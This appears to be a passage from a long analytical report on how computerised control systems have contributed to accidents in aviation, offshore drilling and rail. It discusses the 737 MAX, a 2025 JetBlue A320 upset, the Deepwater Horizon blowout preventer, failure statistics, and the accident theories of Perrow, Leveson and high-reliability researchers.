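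Boeing had expected pilots to recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it within seconds. In 2019 the NTSB pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced this movement but not the false stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that a failed sensor would also trigger. Much as on the Cambrian line, the safety assessment relied on a human backup, which Boeing had tested under conditions that were too easy. Boeing had also intended every MAX to carry an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but because of a software mistake the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

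Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

### The A320 upset of October 2025

JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 with 124 people on board, was flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025 when its nose suddenly dropped. It was at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, which the independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

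The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control pitch and roll. One does the work while the other monitors it. In its fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause and said the autopilot had stayed on. American authorities told their French counterparts that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as one ELAC took over from the other, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. In Wise's account, the second computer took over afterwards and corrected the error. The NTSB has not determined whether the changeover ended the upset or helped start it.

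Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In an alert to airlines, quoted by AeroInside, it identified a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA issued a similar order. Airlines generally complied by reinstalling the previous software version. Kammel and Philip (2025) estimated that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. By the following Monday, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify, according to The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion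 After Global Safety Scare*.

Airbus's explanation is physically plausible. Particles from the sun or from outside the solar system can strike a memory chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. One changed digit can turn a value of 0 into 256. Software can protect against this. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes how his team working on the Airbus A380's landing gear stored three copies of every critical value, so the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others. A new software version that lacks such checks can make old hardware vulnerable. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function with too little cross-checking, but he calls this a guess because Airbus had released no further information by May 2026.

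The official investigators have said much less than Airbus. The NTSB's preliminary account reports that Airbus found a concern with the design of the ELAC software, which it describes as a possible contributing factor. In April 2026, EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) similarly named a malfunction of the ELAC as a possible contributing factor. Neither document mentions radiation. In August 2026, when the NTSB had still not published its final report, Wise described how Airbus engineers had arrived at a particle strike as the explanation by ruling out everything else. The manufacturer of the computers had examined them with NTSB investigators present and found no physical damage. A particle strike leaves no trace once the program overwrites the damaged value, so this finding is consistent with a strike but can't confirm one.

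The solar part of the explanation is the weakest. Radiation specialists Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer noted in University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October. A large solar storm raised it to almost ten times normal, but not until 11 November. An ordinary cosmic ray could have had the same effect as solar radiation. If one did, aircraft with L104 were at risk on every flight, not only during solar storms. Space physicist Matthew Owens cautioned in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* that nobody yet knew whether a particle had caused the upset.

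Ryden and Dyer call the JetBlue upset "uncannily similar" to Qantas 72. The Belgian solar data centre SIDC considers the two fundamentally different, because it attributes the Qantas upset to internal faults and the JetBlue one to radiation. The evidence is too weak to support such a clear distinction. The Australian investigators considered a particle strike as a possible trigger for the Qantas data spikes but found too little evidence to decide, and the JetBlue strike is also unconfirmed. Similar upsets can have different causes. When another A320 pitched without a command at 37,000 feet in 1996, the NTSB recorded an open electrical circuit and a partial failure of the flight controls.

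Airbus was justified in going back to the old software without being certain about the cause, because the change was quick and the worst case was the loss of an aircraft. But if no A320 has a similar upset again, that will be only weak evidence that Airbus was right about the cause, because such upsets were already very rare with L104 installed.

### Handling errors and automation errors

The best-known attempt to find out how often automation contributes to accidents is *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a working group that the FAA set up with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions. The group analysed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 confidential reports from NASA's reporting scheme, and observers' notes from 9,155 ordinary airline flights. It also interviewed airlines and manufacturers. For the accidents, analysts read the investigators' reports and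 recorded every factor that applied, so one accident could count under several headings.

The group found errors in manual handling in roughly 60 per cent of the 26 accidents and errors in choosing an autopilot mode in about a quarter. These shares can overlap, because a crew may select the wrong mode, discover this too late and then handle the aircraft badly. The sample is small and the group chose cases relevant to its subject, so we can't use the percentages to estimate what share of all airline accidents involves automation.

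Accident reports also leave out the times when pilots prevented an accident. The working group concluded that pilots often deal with equipment faults and unexpected situations, and that aviation depends on their doing so. The Turkish Airlines crews did this when they took over the throttles on earlier flights. Counting only accidents would make pilots look like a weaker safeguard than they are.

The study does not cover the MAX crashes, and as of 2026 nobody appears to have repeated it with newer accidents. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines guidance on many of the same problems, including how to keep pilots practised in manual flying, but it is not a new analysis of accidents.

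### Errors that a restart or a second computer would not fix

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 for NASA. The software produced wrong output in 47 of them (85 per cent) and stopped or responded far too slowly in the other eight. Engineers can detect a computer that has stopped responding with a simple timer that trips when a regular signal doesn't arrive, but to detect a wrong command they need some independent knowledge of the right answer.

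Prokop judged that a restart would have solved the problem in only four of the 55 incidents. Three were among the eight silent failures, and the fourth was the Patriot failure at Dhahran, where a restart would have reset the clock. A restart generally doesn't fix a missing instruction or a bad setting, because the same flawed program runs again. A restart would erase a value corrupted by a particle, but on an aircraft the damage may be done within a second or two.

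Prokop thinks that many of the incidents, perhaps all, could be considered common-cause failures, because a second computer with identical software would repeat the same error. She did not work out how many of the systems had an identical backup, or how many failures a different backup would have prevented.

Even separately written programs can fail together. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) in which programmers separately wrote versions of a program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. In 40 per cent of Prokop's incidents, the problem was missing code, often for a situation that nobody had anticipated. A second team working from the same requirements may well leave out the same case. She therefore recommends that a backup have its own requirements and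 tests, which matters more than using a different programming language.

Her results apply only loosely to airliners. Of the 55 incidents, 39 involved spacecraft or launch vehicles and only eight involved aircraft, one of which was a database failure that cancelled flights. Four of the eight aircraft incidents began with unexpected sensor input, compared with eight of all 55. This is consistent with the accidents described above, but the sample is tiny and incomplete. It omits Turkish Airlines 1951, which seems to meet her criteria. She also attributes the Qantas pitch-down to the autopilot, which was off.

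Prokop also judged which failures the designers could not reasonably have foreseen, a category she admits is highly subjective. She puts about one in six of the incidents in it, including Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX. Her judgment is easy to accept for Qantas 72, where only two spikes with exactly the wrong timing could trigger the flaw, but harder to accept for the 737 MAX. Boeing's engineers only had to ask what MCAS would do if its one sensor kept giving a false reading.

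## How have the control systems of drilling rigs failed?

The best-documented failure of a rig's control systems happened on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig in the Gulf of Mexico, on 20 April 2010. Oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well and exploded, killing 11 people and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Computers did little to cause the blowout, but investigators found wiring faults and weak batteries in the equipment that should have sealed the well automatically.

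### Three systems that depend on computers

The first system is the driller's console, where the driller runs the pumps and hoists and watches readings from the drilling fluid, or mud, for signs of a kick. A kick is an unwanted flow of oil or gas into the well. On the Deepwater Horizon, a person had to notice the kick and close the blowout preventer, because the monitoring system could not do so by itself.

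The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated the accident and described the blowout preventer in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). The preventer stood on the seabed and could close the well in several ways. Annular preventers squeeze a rubber ring around the drillpipe, and pipe rams close on the pipe from both sides. The blind shear ram, the last resort, cuts through the pipe and seals the hole. When the crew pressed a button, a signal went down a cable to two control pods, blue and yellow. Each pod had two computers, which opened valves to release the pressurised fluid that drove the rams.

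The pods also had an automatic emergency function, known as the deadman. Once the crew had armed it, the computers watched for three conditions:

1. The pod had lost power and communications from the rig.
2. The two pods had lost contact with each other.
3. The pod had lost hydraulic pressure from the rig.

If all three were true, the computers switched to batteries and closed the blind shear ram. Any one of the four computers should have been able to do this alone.

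The third system is dynamic positioning, the computer and thrusters that hold a floating rig above its well. The computer gets the rig's position from satellite receivers or acoustic beacons. If the rig moves too far, it can break the riser, the large pipe that connects it to the well, so the crew must disconnect quickly. The emergency disconnect system first closes the blowout preventer's blind shear ram, so a positioning failure can leave the crew depending on the blowout preventer.

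### The evening of 20 April

BP owned most of the well, and its contractor Transocean owned the rig. The crew were closing the well temporarily so that a production facility could return to it later, and they needed to know whether the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas. They ran a negative pressure test, which meant lowering the pressure in the well to see whether anything would flow in.

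According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the test clearly showed a leak. BP's supervisors on the rig misread it, partly because experienced members of the Transocean crew attributed the pressure in the drillpipe to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a closed annular preventer supposedly pressed on the fluid below. The Chief Counsel's team considered this implausible on its face. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* notes that one of the supervisors was still defending his interpretation to senior engineers several days after the blowout. Enbridge staff made a similar mistake at Marshall when they attributed a correct measurement to column separation rather than a leak.

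At 8 p.m. the crew began replacing the remaining mud with seawater, which is lighter. CSB's computer simulation indicates that oil and gas started entering the well at about 8:51 and were flowing in at about nine barrels a minute by 9:08. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps to check the returning fluid for oil, and the pressure in the drillpipe rose even with them off. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* lists this rise among the signs that the crew missed. The crew decided that the returning fluid was free of mud and sent it overboard, so it no longer collected in tanks where they could measure it.

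At about 9:30 the driller noticed a strange difference between two pressure readings. The crew did not try to close the blowout preventer until about 9:43, after oil and gas had reached the rig. CSB (2016) found that the flow had gone undetected for almost an hour.

Computer trouble is one possible explanation for the delay. In July 2010, the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told a joint inquiry by the Coast Guard and the Interior Department that the computer at the driller's main chair had crashed repeatedly in the months before the accident. But there is little sign that it crashed that evening. The driller saw the pressure difference, and drilling data kept reaching the shore until the first explosion at about 9:49. This doesn't prove every screen was working, but the crew could have missed the kick without a crash, because they already believed the cement had passed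 its test.

Williams also testified that the crew had set the rig's general alarm to "inhibited". The sensors could still detect fire or gas and report it on a screen, but the alarm would not sound across the rig unless somebody activated it by hand. He said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. An automatic alarm might have given some of the crew a few more minutes to get away, though it could not have stopped the blowout.

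### Two faults that cancelled each other out

The first annular preventer failed to seal, probably because the flow had worn away its rubber. At about 9:47 the crew closed a pipe ram, which sealed the well, but the oil and gas already in the riser kept rising and exploded two minutes later. A crew member then pressed the emergency disconnect button on the bridge, but it had no effect. The explosions had probably cut the cables and hydraulic lines to the seabed, which would have met the three conditions for triggering the deadman.

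Neither pod was in good condition. In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken, disconnected or attached in the wrong place. CSB believes these faults made it appear, as soon as the crew armed the deadman, that the pod had lost power and communications from the rig. The pod switched to its 27-volt battery and began checking the hydraulic pressure, as designed, and kept checking until the battery ran down. By 20 April the battery could no longer open the valves.

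The yellow pod had a wiring fault in the valve for the blind shear ram. This valve had two coils, one for each computer, and current through either coil created a magnetic field strong enough to open it. But someone had connected one coil backwards, so when both computers sent current, the fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut.

CSB thinks the valve opened anyway because a second fault cancelled the first. Each computer in the pod had its own 9-volt battery, and one was nearly flat. If the cold at the seabed stopped that computer, only one coil received current, and the valve opened. CSB tested this in 2012 by wiring a similar valve in the same wrong way. The valve stayed shut with both coils on and opened when one lost power.

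The blowout preventer was also less redundant than it looked, because its four computers relied on shared parts. The two computers in each pod shared a 27-volt battery that powered the valves. If each part were out of action a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all four computers would be out together in one emergency in 10,000, but both batteries would be out in one in 100. All four computers also relied on the same blind shear ram. Except on 20 April, the crew always drilled with pipe too thick for this ram to cut reliably.

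Routine tests had not revealed the wiring faults. Each week the crew tested the parts they needed for everyday drilling, but neither American regulations nor industry guidance required anyone to test the deadman. The crew also could not check the batteries from the rig. The CSB concluded that the wiring in both pods would have failed the manufacturer's factory tests.

Companies must now test the deadman, but CSB warned that such tests could still miss faults like these. When investigators triggered the yellow pod's deadman in a laboratory, it completed the sequence all three times, even though one coil was still connected backwards. The first attempt succeeded only after a delay, apparently because the weak battery died during the test. A badly defective pod can therefore pass a test that checks only whether the ram closes.

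### When and why did the ram close?

Investigators recovered the blowout preventer and found that the drillpipe had bent to one side. The blind shear ram had caught only part of the pipe, so it could not close fully. Investigators disagree about whether the ram activated on 20 April, just after the explosions, or on 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered another emergency function on the seabed.

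BP's internal investigation concluded in September 2010 that the deadman had very likely not worked. According to a summary by Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), BP blamed a faulty valve in the yellow pod and a weak battery in the blue one. If the deadman did fail, the ram would have closed on 22 April. Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian company that examined the equipment for the government, also favoured that date. DNV's *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* attributes the bent pipe to the force of the oil and gas flowing up the well.

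Transocean argued that the deadman did work on 20 April and that the blue pod's battery ran down afterwards. On this account, the flat battery resulted from the emergency and did not prevent the pod from responding.

CSB also thinks that the blind shear ram closed on 20 April, but that the yellow pod triggered it. It explains the bent pipe differently too. When the crew closed the pipe ram, they trapped high pressure in the well below, and this pressure extended up the inside of the drillpipe. Above the pipe ram, the pressure outside the pipe was much lower and still falling. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the outer side of a slight bend has a little more surface than the inner side, so high pressure inside the pipe pushes harder on the outer side and increases the bend. CSB calculated that this effect could have buckled the pipe. The blind shear ram then punctured the bent pipe and let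 the oil out again. If this is right, the crew's success in sealing the well with the pipe ram contributed to the failure of the blind shear ram, the blowout preventer's last resort.

The CSB had better evidence than the earlier investigators. A court ordered a second round of tests in 2011, which revealed the wiring faults. The tests also showed that DNV's test equipment had powered both coils of the valve when the engineers meant to power one, and one when they meant to power both, so they had misinterpreted some of their results.

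The weakest part of CSB's explanation is the 9-volt battery. It seems to have worked briefly in the laboratory months after the accident, so CSB has to assume that cold disabled it on 20 April. The laboratory was at about 21°C and the sea at about 2°C, but heat from the electronics may have kept the inside of the pod near 16°C. CSB calculated that even a difference of about 5°C was enough to affect the battery. It calls its account the most likely one and does not rule out other explanations.

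### How much of the disaster the computers explain

Oil and gas got into the well because the cement failed. BP and its contractor Halliburton had planned a difficult job with a small volume of cement, and some of Halliburton's tests had shown that the mixture was unstable. BP also planned to remove much of the heavy mud before adding a second barrier, so the well depended on that cement. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) adds that any foamed cement left at the bottom would probably have been too weak to withstand the negative pressure test. The National Commission traced all the technical failures to poor management, including changes to the procedures up to the last minute.

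The faults in the control pods had no part in this. They could not have caused the first explosions either, because the deadman responds only after the rig has lost its connections to the seabed. A deadman that sealed the well could have shortened the fire and prevented most of the spill, which lasted 87 days. But according to the CSB, even with perfect wiring the deadman would not have sealed the well, because the pipe was in the wrong position for the ram to cut it.

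A computer that could recognise the kick and close the well without waiting for the crew might have saved the 11 men. But the rig had no such control system, and its absence is different from a failure of the system the rig did have. The deaths are a borderline case even under a rule that counts any contribution by a computer. The best argument for including them is that the general alarm was inhibited, but nobody can show that an automatic alarm would have saved any particular person.

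### What routine equipment reports add

SafeOCS, a confidential American reporting programme, is a better source on how often well-control equipment fails. Companies drilling in federal waters must report every failure, including those they find during maintenance. The latest annual figures appear to be in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023), though the programme updates its online dashboards every month.

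The Bureau measures exposure in BOP days, which are days when a rig's blowout preventer is in use or under maintenance. A rig with two blowout preventers counts as 1.69 rigs because it has more parts that can fail.

| Gulf of Mexico | 2023 | 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported | 337 | 5,562 |
| Failures per 1,000 BOP days | 20.6 | 48.9 |
| Found during maintenance, inspection or testing | 78% | 86% |
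| Found while the equipment was in operation | 22% | 14% |
| Leaks of more than one barrel of well fluid into the sea | 1 | 2 |

Control components cause many of these failures. Among blowout preventers on the seabed, regulators, which keep the control fluid at the right pressure, have accounted for 11 per cent of failures since 2017. Four types of valve in the control system account for at least 5 per cent each, bringing the total for the five components to at least 31 per cent. Most of these components are hydraulic, however, and about half of all failures on seabed systems were leaks of control fluid. Wear and tear was the leading cause, at 46 per cent. The electronic modules on the seabed failed more often than their small numbers would suggest, but the figures don't show how many of those failures involved software.

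Companies find most failures before the equipment goes into operation, but a fault found during maintenance may have been there throughout the previous job, when the crew might have needed the part. Tests also find only the faults that their designers thought to look for. Sometimes the crew must interrupt a job to make repairs. From 2017 to 2023, companies had to bring a seabed blowout preventer to the surface unexpectedly after about one in 23 successful installations.

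The overall failure rate in 2023 was less than half the rate for the whole seven years, which the Bureau attributes to better performance. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. The Bureau's data imply that the rate of failures found in operation was 28 per cent below its seven-year level, while the rate found during maintenance was 64 per cent below. Companies can more easily fail to report a worn valve that they replaced on deck than a failure that stopped work. The Bureau checked the weekly activity reports that companies send to the regulator and found 51 unplanned removals of blowout preventers from 2019 to 2023 that nobody had reported to SafeOCS.

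### Losing position

A rig with dynamic positioning can lose its position in two ways. It may lose engine power and drift, or its computer may act on a false position and drive the rig away from the well. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) collects reports of these events from rigs, supply ships and other vessels.

IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 03-24* (2024) describes a vessel that began moving away from the installation it was working at. The operator waited for the thrusters to bring it back, but it kept moving. The screen still appeared to show the position sensors as online. When the vessel picked up speed, the operator switched to manual joystick control. An alarm then indicated, for the first time, that the computer was not accepting data from any of the sensors. The operator steered the vessel safely out of the 500-metre zone around the installation. As on the Cambrian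 line, the screen looked normal after the computer had lost the data it needed.

Computers are a significant cause of positioning problems but not the main one. IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* covers 227 reports from part of 2025, including 67 incidents in which a vessel lost its position or heading. IMCA attributed 60 reports mainly to thrusters or propulsion, 44 to power, 33 to computers and 30 to position sensors. The reports include minor events, so these counts don't show how many of the 67 incidents involved a computer failure. IMCA also records what triggered each event, since a broken wire, for example, can stop a thruster. Electrical faults (45), human actions (35) and mechanical faults (28) were all more common triggers than computers (23).

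IMCA received 177 reports from 133 vessels in all of 2023, according to its *Event analysis reveals common causes of DP failure* (2024). The higher number in 2025 may mean only that more companies sent reports. Another issue of IMCA's *News in Brief from the DP Committee*, reviewing 2024, noted that the share of reports involving a loss of position seemed to be falling, although still higher than before the pandemic. But this share also falls when companies report more minor events. The figures also don't include the hours that vessels spent using dynamic positioning, so we can't tell from them whether it is becoming safer.

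## Which causes recur across the accidents?

Many of the accidents went wrong in similar ways, even though the equipment was very different. The table below covers the main accidents and the Cambrian near miss. It leaves out the Hong Kong collision, which happened during a test; the Merrimack Valley explosions, where the pressure regulators were mechanical; and JetBlue 1230, because investigators have not established the cause.

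| Case | Computer's data | Actual state | What operators saw | Earlier warning | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten | Track empty | Stopped train on it | Normal command to accelerate | Near collisions in 2005 | Train detection |
| Wenzhou | Track clear | Stopped train ahead | Green signal | Three other signals malfunctioning | Fail-safe signal |
| Balasore | Main line set for the express | Switches set for an occupied loop | Green signal | Similar wiring fault in 2022 | Interlocking |
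| Cambrian line | No temporary speed limits | Seven in force | All seven on the screen | Probable error message in an unstaffed room | Signallers' check |
| Bellingham | Controls not responding | Pressure surge in a damaged pipe | Pump that would not start | 41 unexpected valve closures | Backup computer |
| Marshall | Large leak (correct) | Broken pipe | Leak alarms they explained away | Crack-like defects found in 2005 | Leak alarm that cleared when flow stopped |
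| San Bruno | Pressure too low | Pressure higher, and rising | Falling pressure after the break, but not its location | None from PG&E's records, which missed the bad weld | Hand-operated shut-off valves |
| Air France 447 | Airspeed unreliable (correct) | Flyable aircraft, which then stalled | Inconsistent speeds, intermittent stall warning | 13 earlier losses of airspeed | Stall protection |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Height of minus 8 feet | Almost 2,000 feet up | Idle engines, normal in a steep descent | Same fault on two recent landings | Crew's monitoring of speed |
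| Qantas 72 | Deep stall | Normal cruise | Nose dropping, no response to the stick | No known case in 28 million flight hours | Filter for false readings |
| 737 MAX (two crashes) | Nose too high | False sensor reading | Stall warning, repeated nose-down movements | Lion Air's previous flight, then the first crash | Crew's response |
| Deepwater Horizon | Rising pressure (correct) | Oil and gas entering the well | Abnormal pressure they misread | Failed pressure test earlier that day | Blowout preventer |

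These are prominent cases that investigators studied closely, so the number of rows that fit a pattern doesn't show how common that pattern is among all failures.

### False measurements and shared faults

In seven of the twelve rows, the computer followed its program but acted on false information: Fort Totten, Wenzhou, Balasore, San Bruno, Turkish Airlines 1951, Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX. In four of these, the logic was arguably flawed too, because the system already had data that contradicted the false reading. At Fort Totten it had the train's position from moments earlier, and each of the three aircraft types had at least one other working sensor.

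According to the National Research Council, a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005 had a failed accelerometer, and the unit that processed its data had stored the failure in memory. Because of a software flaw, the unit did not recheck the accelerometer after a restart. The pilot received warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. He tried to descend, but the autothrottle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet before he regained control and landed safely.

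Marshall, Deepwater Horizon and Air France 447 do not fit this pattern. At Marshall and on the rig, the readings were right, but people explained them away. On Flight 447, the computers correctly rejected the airspeed data and handed control to the pilots.

In at least seven rows, safeguards shared a fault. The NTSB points out that automatic train protection and the controllers' display at Fort Totten both relied on the track circuits, so the controllers could not provide an independent check. The Cambrian screen and speed limits depended on the same part of a program. Bellingham's backup computer copied the main computer's bad records. Ice blocked the Air France speed sensors at the same time, and Qantas 72's three computers used the same filter. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor triggered both MCAS and a false stall warning. Deepwater Horizon's four computers all depended on one ram.

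Maintenance can also create a shared fault. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off three newly fitted plugs. A fourth engine would not have helped if the same mechanics had worked on it.

San Bruno shows the value of a separate safeguard. Its mechanical valves worked without the failed power supply and kept the pressure below the legal maximum, though the bad weld still broke. In September 2004, a software timer ran out and cut voice contact between a Californian control centre and the aircraft it was directing, and the backup failed within a minute. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and the National Research Council credits another separate safeguard, their onboard collision-avoidance equipment, with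 preventing a crash.

### Alarms and modes

Fort Totten is the clearest case of alarm overload. The NTSB concluded that the thousands of track-circuit alarms each week would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers.

The other evidence is weaker. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew had inhibited the general alarm, reportedly to keep false alarms from waking people. At Marshall, staff dismissed correct alarms because they thought they knew the cause, and they might have dismissed a single alarm for the same reason. In several other accidents, the operators had too little warning. The Cambrian screen looked normal, and the Turkish Airlines fault at first caused nothing that seemed unusual to the crew. A company that simply removes alarms could leave its own operators with too little warning.

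Mode confusion appears only in the aircraft rows. The Turkish Airlines crew did not notice that the autothrottle had entered its landing mode, although their displays showed it. Air France 447 may be another case, because the flight-control computers had switched to a mode without stall protection, but we can't tell what the pilots believed about it. The Lion Air pilots had a different problem, because nobody had told them that MCAS existed, so they could not have misread its state.

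### Changes and warnings

Recent work on the equipment contributed to the accidents at Fort Totten, Balasore, Bellingham and San Bruno, the Lion Air crash, the Hong Kong collision and the Merrimack Valley explosions. There is a similar pattern in medical devices. The National Research Council cites a study of 242 American recalls due to faulty software, in which 192, or almost 80 per cent, involved defects introduced during software maintenance. This is further evidence that trying to improve a system can make it less safe, although the study counted recalls rather than accidents, and a faulty update differs from a miswired signal.

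The Fort Totten crew did test the new part, but probably not in the middle of the track circuit, where the fault would have shown, so "changes without re-testing" is too simple a description of this pattern. Changes also don't explain every accident, since recent work played no known part in Air France 447, Turkish Airlines 1951 or Qantas 72.

In six rows of the table, something similar had happened before: Fort Totten, Balasore, Bellingham, Air France 447, Turkish Airlines 1951 and the 737 MAX. Organisations sometimes learned of these earlier events only by luck. According to the NTSB, a WMATA engineer investigating misrouted trains at Rosslyn in 2005 overheard someone mention near collisions that nobody had reported. Four years later, the work order for the erratic circuit at Fort Totten was one of ten open on the line, and problems that affected train movements took priority.

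Some companies denied that there had been any warning. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* found that the manufacturer of this radiation machine told a clinic in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. A hospital in Ontario had notified the company of an overdose seven months earlier, and a patient in Georgia was already suing it.

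Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) argues that the small faults behind some accidents looked no different beforehand from countless others that came to nothing. The Bellingham valve, for example, had closed 41 times without bursting the pipe, which might have reassured people. But this argument is much less convincing for Rosslyn, where a train had stopped 20 feet from another, or for the second MAX crash.

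### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A blocked filter leaked moisture, which shut off cooling water. Backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve also malfunctioned, and its indicator showed the wrong position. Each fault was ordinary, but together they kept the operators from understanding what was happening in the reactor in time.

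Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two features. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways people don't expect and can't easily see. Tight coupling means effects spread quickly, with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. In Downer's example, a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a failing sociology department doesn't immediately bring down the physics department.

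Rare combinations matter because there are so many of them. A plant with a thousand parts has about 166 million possible combinations of three. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident in a given year, the plant would have an accident about once every six years. Most real combinations are harmless, but engineers can't check them all to find the dangerous ones.

Downer reads the theory as predicting that the same normal accident will hardly ever happen twice, and that engineers will learn little from it because each part fails in a familiar way. The two faults that cancelled each other out in Deepwater Horizon's yellow pod fit this prediction well. So does Qantas 72, which required two data spikes 1.2 seconds apart. But the failures at Fort Totten, on Turkish Airlines 1951 and on the 737 MAX had all happened before, so they don't look like normal accidents in Perrow's sense,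 and Perrow thought most accidents were not normal.

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that normal accident theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly and is of little use for policy. Downer replies that even a small class of unavoidable accidents matters, because the only complete defence against them is not to build certain systems. That advice is useful to someone deciding whether to build a nuclear plant, but not to the manager of an existing metro.

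A stronger objection, from Dulac and colleagues, is that Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the equipment or allow more time to respond. Dulac and colleagues do agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966, for instance, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown.

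Downer thinks some accidents outside Perrow's category are also unavoidable, because engineers can have good reasons for a false belief. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage in flight. Engineers had expected the design of the metal skin to contain any tear, but tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up and the tear spread. Unlike a normal accident, this kind can recur until someone corrects the belief. The manufacturer's belief that oscillation in Washington's track circuits was harmless is a similar case, although a better investigation at Rosslyn could have corrected it.

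### Leveson's control model

According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, studies the same features as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them. She treats safety as a control problem. A safety constraint is a limit the system must not break, such as a minimum distance between two trains, and an accident happens when nothing enforces it. Each controller, human or automatic, also needs a model of the process it controls, and accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the process. The second and third columns of the table show several such mismatches.

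The theory predicts accidents in which no part breaks. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs produced a signal as they unfolded during the descent, and the software registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other.

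The model also covers managers and regulators, who enforce constraints on the people below them and need accurate information to do so. Over time, pressure to save money or keep to a schedule can weaken this control without anyone deciding to accept more risk. Three days after the Fort Totten collision, WMATA's board received a safety presentation that covered injuries in car parks and on escalators but not progress on its own unresolved safety audits. The NTSB named weak oversight by the board and a regional committee as contributing factors, along with a federal agency's lack of legal authority.

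The theory's main weakness is that it fits almost any accident. After an accident, an analyst can always name a constraint that nobody enforced, so fitting the table is weak evidence for it. Its defenders can reply that engineers should use it beforehand, to find constraints that nothing enforces. On the Cambrian line, this could have produced a rule that the signallers' screen must have an independent source of data. Dulac and colleagues report using the approach on the Space Shuttle programme and on outpatient surgery, which shows that people can use it on real organisations but not that it reduces accidents.

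### High-reliability organisations

Researchers centred on the University of California at Berkeley studied organisations with good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the best cases as nearly error-free. The researchers attributed this to agreement on safety goals, authority for junior staff to act in an emergency, learning from small failures, and redundancy in both equipment and people. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

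If researchers who study high-reliability organisations are right, organisations with similar technology should have different accident rates depending on how they are run, and those with higher rates should neglect small failures. Fort Totten fits this prediction, and the NTSB heard evidence on high-reliability organisations at its public hearing on the accident. Qantas 72 fits poorly, because it is hard to see which neglected incident would have revealed the flaw.

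Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations in these studies had an easier task than Perrow's theory assumes. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. Both are therefore more loosely coupled than they look, and their success is as much evidence for Perrow's theory as against it.

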